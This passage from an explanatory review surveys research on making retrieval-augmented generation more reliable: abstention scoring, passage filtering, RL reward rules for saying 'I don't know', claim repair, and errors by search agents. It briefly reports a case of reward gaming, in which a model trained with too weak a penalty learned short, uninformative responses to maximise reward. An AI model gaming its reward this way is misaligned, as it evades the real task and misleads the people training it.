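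A larger model preferred the full system's answers to unaided Llama's on 365 of 586 questions, preferred Llama's on 65, and rated the rest as ties. Unaided Llama had no search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the system's checks add to ordinary RAG. Even after the checks, 14% to 33% of the claims lacked support in the retrieved text, depending on the benchmark.

About 14 of the 65 losses involved false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed it as his second. None of the checks tested whether the question made sense.

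### Declining to answer

Joren and colleagues combine an automatic rater's yes-or-no verdict on whether the retrieved passages are sufficient with the model's own confidence in its answer, rather than blocking every answer whose passages are rated insufficient. To measure confidence in open models, they generate 20 answers to each question and repeatedly prompt the model to judge whether its answer is correct. This would be expensive with commercial models, so they ask those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. They then train a simple statistical model on graded examples to predict errors from the two signals. The system withholds any answer whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

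The threshold sets a trade-off between *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, and accuracy on those questions. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it withholds the 30 answers with the worst scores, eight of which were right, coverage falls to 70% and accuracy on the remaining questions rises to 52/70, or 74%. Users avoid 22 wrong answers but lose eight right ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the 30 withheld answers would include about 18 right ones, and accuracy would stay at about 60%.

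A better signal for deciding which questions to answer allows higher accuracy at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Adding the sufficiency verdict to the model's confidence increased the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and the questions. The largest gain was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, when it answered only the questions with the best scores. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions, the gain was over 5% at about 70% coverage.

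The verdict added nothing for Gemma on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

The method works with any generator because it leaves the generator unchanged, but it needs extra model calls for every question. It also cannot stop the outdated "12 weeks" answer, because the 2023 passage would probably count as sufficient and the model's confidence would probably be high.

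Geissler and colleagues try to attach a statistical guarantee to the retrieved passages. They take questions whose source document they know, find the retrieval score that 90% of correct passages exceed, and discard every passage that scores below it. If new questions resemble the old ones, the filter should keep about 90% of correct passages.

The guarantee fails when the search often misses the right passage, because the filter can only keep passages that reach the top ten. The filter let at least one passage through for only 61.4% of the financial questions where filtering did the most harm. A firm can calculate this share on its own test questions and leave the filter off if the share is far below 90%.

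Their second step uses a small classifier to check the finished answer. It compares the generator's attention to each passage with its attention to its own words, then predicts whether the answer is consistent. The classifier reached up to 77% on a ranking score where 50% is chance. Geissler and colleagues describe this as the chance of detecting inconsistent answers, but it is not a detection rate. The classifier's performance dropped by up to 16% on kinds of questions that were not in its training data.

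A version that also used attention to the question and instructions reached 82%. Geissler and colleagues prefer the weaker version because the stronger one may have learned which subjects tend to produce errors instead of whether the passages support the answer. Both versions need the generator's internal attention values, which rules out most commercial models. The researchers didn't test how withholding the answers that the classifier flags affects coverage and accuracy.

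### Rewarding abstention in training

A more direct approach is to train the generator to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried this by replacing some answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Two studies changed how the grader scores abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring rules, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a third.

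| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL*, two-way | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| *TruthRL*, three-way | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two-way rule has the same effect as ordinary right-or-wrong grading. If the model writes two responses to a question, one wrong and one "I don't know", the two-way rule gives both the same score, so training favors neither. The three-way rule scores "I don't know" higher, so training makes abstaining more likely.

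Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on one set of questions and tested them on four. The table shows average percentages when the prompt included retrieved documents. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama, two-way rule | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama, three-way rule | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
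| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, two-way rule | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, three-way rule | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

This comes close to the direct test that the OpenAI papers lacked, because only the score for abstaining changed between training runs of the same model. Under the two-way rule, both models nearly stopped abstaining, even with documents to read. For Llama, this rule produced 7.8 points more right answers than the three-way rule, but 28.9 points more wrong ones.

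Another experiment with Llama varied the score for abstaining on questions from CRAG, the benchmark used for training. When an abstention scored −0.5 points, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. At +0.5 points, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. The neutral score gave results in between.

These results support OpenAI's claim that rewards shape guessing, and show that it holds even with retrieval. They also fit the view that search gives a model fewer occasions to guess. The gap between the two rules in Llama's wrong answers was 28.9 points with retrieval and 42.8 points without it. The experiment tests rewards in training, but not the other part of the claim, that public benchmarks lead developers to choose such rewards.

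Training under the two-way rule, which rewards accuracy alone, did not always increase wrong answers. Llama's rate fell from 54.1% to 47.7%, perhaps because the model had learned to use the documents better.

The three-way rule leads to fewer correct answers, especially on harder questions. On Musique, Llama answered 15.0% of questions correctly under the three-way rule and 26.1% under the two-way rule. The grader also checks answers against a reference, not against the retrieved documents. A correct answer from memory therefore receives the full reward, and the model is not trained to stay with its sources.

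Chen and colleagues use retrieval only to compute the reward. A larger model compares each response with web pages and assigns a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The trained model then answers the test questions from memory, so the results don't show how it would behave in a RAG system.

Since an abstention scores as high as a correct answer, a model could get a perfect score by never answering. A second term in the training objective discourages this by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original. In one test where this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses.

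Training with a suitable penalty cut Qwen3 8B's wrong answers on PopQA from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. When the instructions required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge. In the biographies it wrote, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

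The grader checks only for contradictions, so an answer with an invented detail that none of the pages mention would still receive the full reward, even though such details make RAG answers ungrounded.

Both methods require access to the model's weights and enough computing power to train it, so a firm that rents a commercial model has to rely on the model's developer to apply them.

### Repairing the answer

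A system can also edit the generator's answers without changing the generator. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to do this on RAGTruth, the collection with human labels for unsupported text. A detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. The system split these into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims below 50% were sent for repair.

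One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source gave only the possible sentence. The three methods handled it as follows:

- Removal deleted the whole claim, including the part that was right.
- Replacement used the closest sentence from the source: "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting had a language model correct the claim: "She could face 15 years in prison."

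Before accepting a replacement or a rewrite, the system checked it for names, dates and numbers that weren't in the source, then checked again whether the source supported it. If a rewrite failed, the system tried a replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content. Some of the figures below follow from the published differences.

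| | Unedited | Removal | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept (%) | 100 | 64 | 75 | 80 |
| Unsupported content, according to Qwen 2.5 32B (%) | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| According to Llama 3.1 70B (%) | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| According to Gemma 2 27B (%) | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order. Removal leaves the least unsupported content but also the least text, and rewriting leaves the most of both. The judges disagree widely about the size of the effect, and they over-report unsupported content. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the flagged answers, but the judges reported unsupported content in 74% to 98% of these before any repair. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

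The claim checker also flagged too many claims. Where the researchers could compare its decisions with the human labels, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had found clean, and removing the flagged claims shortened these clean answers by about a quarter on average.

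Some edits also changed the subject. For example, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement counts as kept text, so the amount of text kept is a weak measure of quality. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

The detector missed 203 answers with unsupported content, so the system never tried to repair them. Repair also only makes an answer more faithful to the retrieved text, so it could delete "at full pay", which is true, and would keep "12 weeks", which is outdated. Repair requires considerable extra computation, since an average flagged answer contains nearly nine claims, and each needs at least one check by a large model.

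### Repeated search by agents

In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the system adds each result or intermediate conclusion to a working memory, then chooses the next action based on everything in it. This suits the question about leave at the firm's newest office, because a first search can find that the office is in Dublin and a second can look for the Dublin policy.

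The benefit of repeated searching is clear in principle but hard to measure. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two fairly small open models 100 very hard questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents. Qwen3.5 answered 29% correctly with an average of 15 searches per question, and Nemotron answered 13% correctly with an average of eight. The study had no single-search version for comparison, so these results don't show how much the repetition helped. In *DeclineCraft*, where the questions were easier, extra searches hardly improved accuracy and made correct abstention less common.

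Pagadala and colleagues also investigated where searches fail. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents' recall of documents containing the answer rose by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The search results showed only titles and short previews, and the agents opened the right pages no more often than before.

In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results. The agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage straight into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned no answer.

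Repeated searching also creates a new way to fail, because each search can build on an earlier mistake. If the agent wrongly concludes that the newest office is in Lisbon, it will look up the Lisbon policy and give the wrong answer, even though the policy it cites does state that number of weeks.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, looked for such mistakes in 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With help from language models, experts marked each step that introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the answer. They didn't count failed searches or guesses that the agent later dropped. They found at least one such error in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Steps where agents made decisions or wrote the final answer were much more likely to contain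 errors than steps where they searched.

Pagadala and colleagues tested how an earlier mistake influences a model. Before the search began, they added one of the model's own wrong answers to the conversation as a tentative guess. The share of final answers that repeated it rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The pages the agents retrieved did not clearly change, so the guess seems to have influenced the answer more than the search. A mistake in an intermediate step, as in the Lisbon example, could still affect the search more strongly, because the guesses in this test were about the final answer.

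Recovery also varies by model. In a separate experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the answer. When the conversation also included an earlier wrong answer stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, while three other models lost two percentage points or less. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 12.6 points, more often because it abstained than because it agreed with the user.

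Some research systems divide the work among several agents, which creates more places for errors to occur. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked the output of each component in Nvidia's AI-Q for faithfulness or citation errors. It found them in 3.8% of sampled cases for the component that extracts snippets from documents, 62.0% for the one that combines search results, and 70.8% for the one that writes up the research. The rate fell to 30.9% for the orchestrator, the last component in the chain. Errors therefore don't simply accumulate from one step to the next, although the orchestrator also runs on a much stronger model than the earlier components.

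Wang and colleagues built an auditing tool called DRIFT to find the first mistake in a finished run. It lists the agent's claims, checks each against the evidence in the log and traces where later steps rely on it. DRIFT located errors better than simpler methods, by up to 30 percentage points. A developer can use it to see where an agent tends to go wrong, but it doesn't correct the answer the user has already received.
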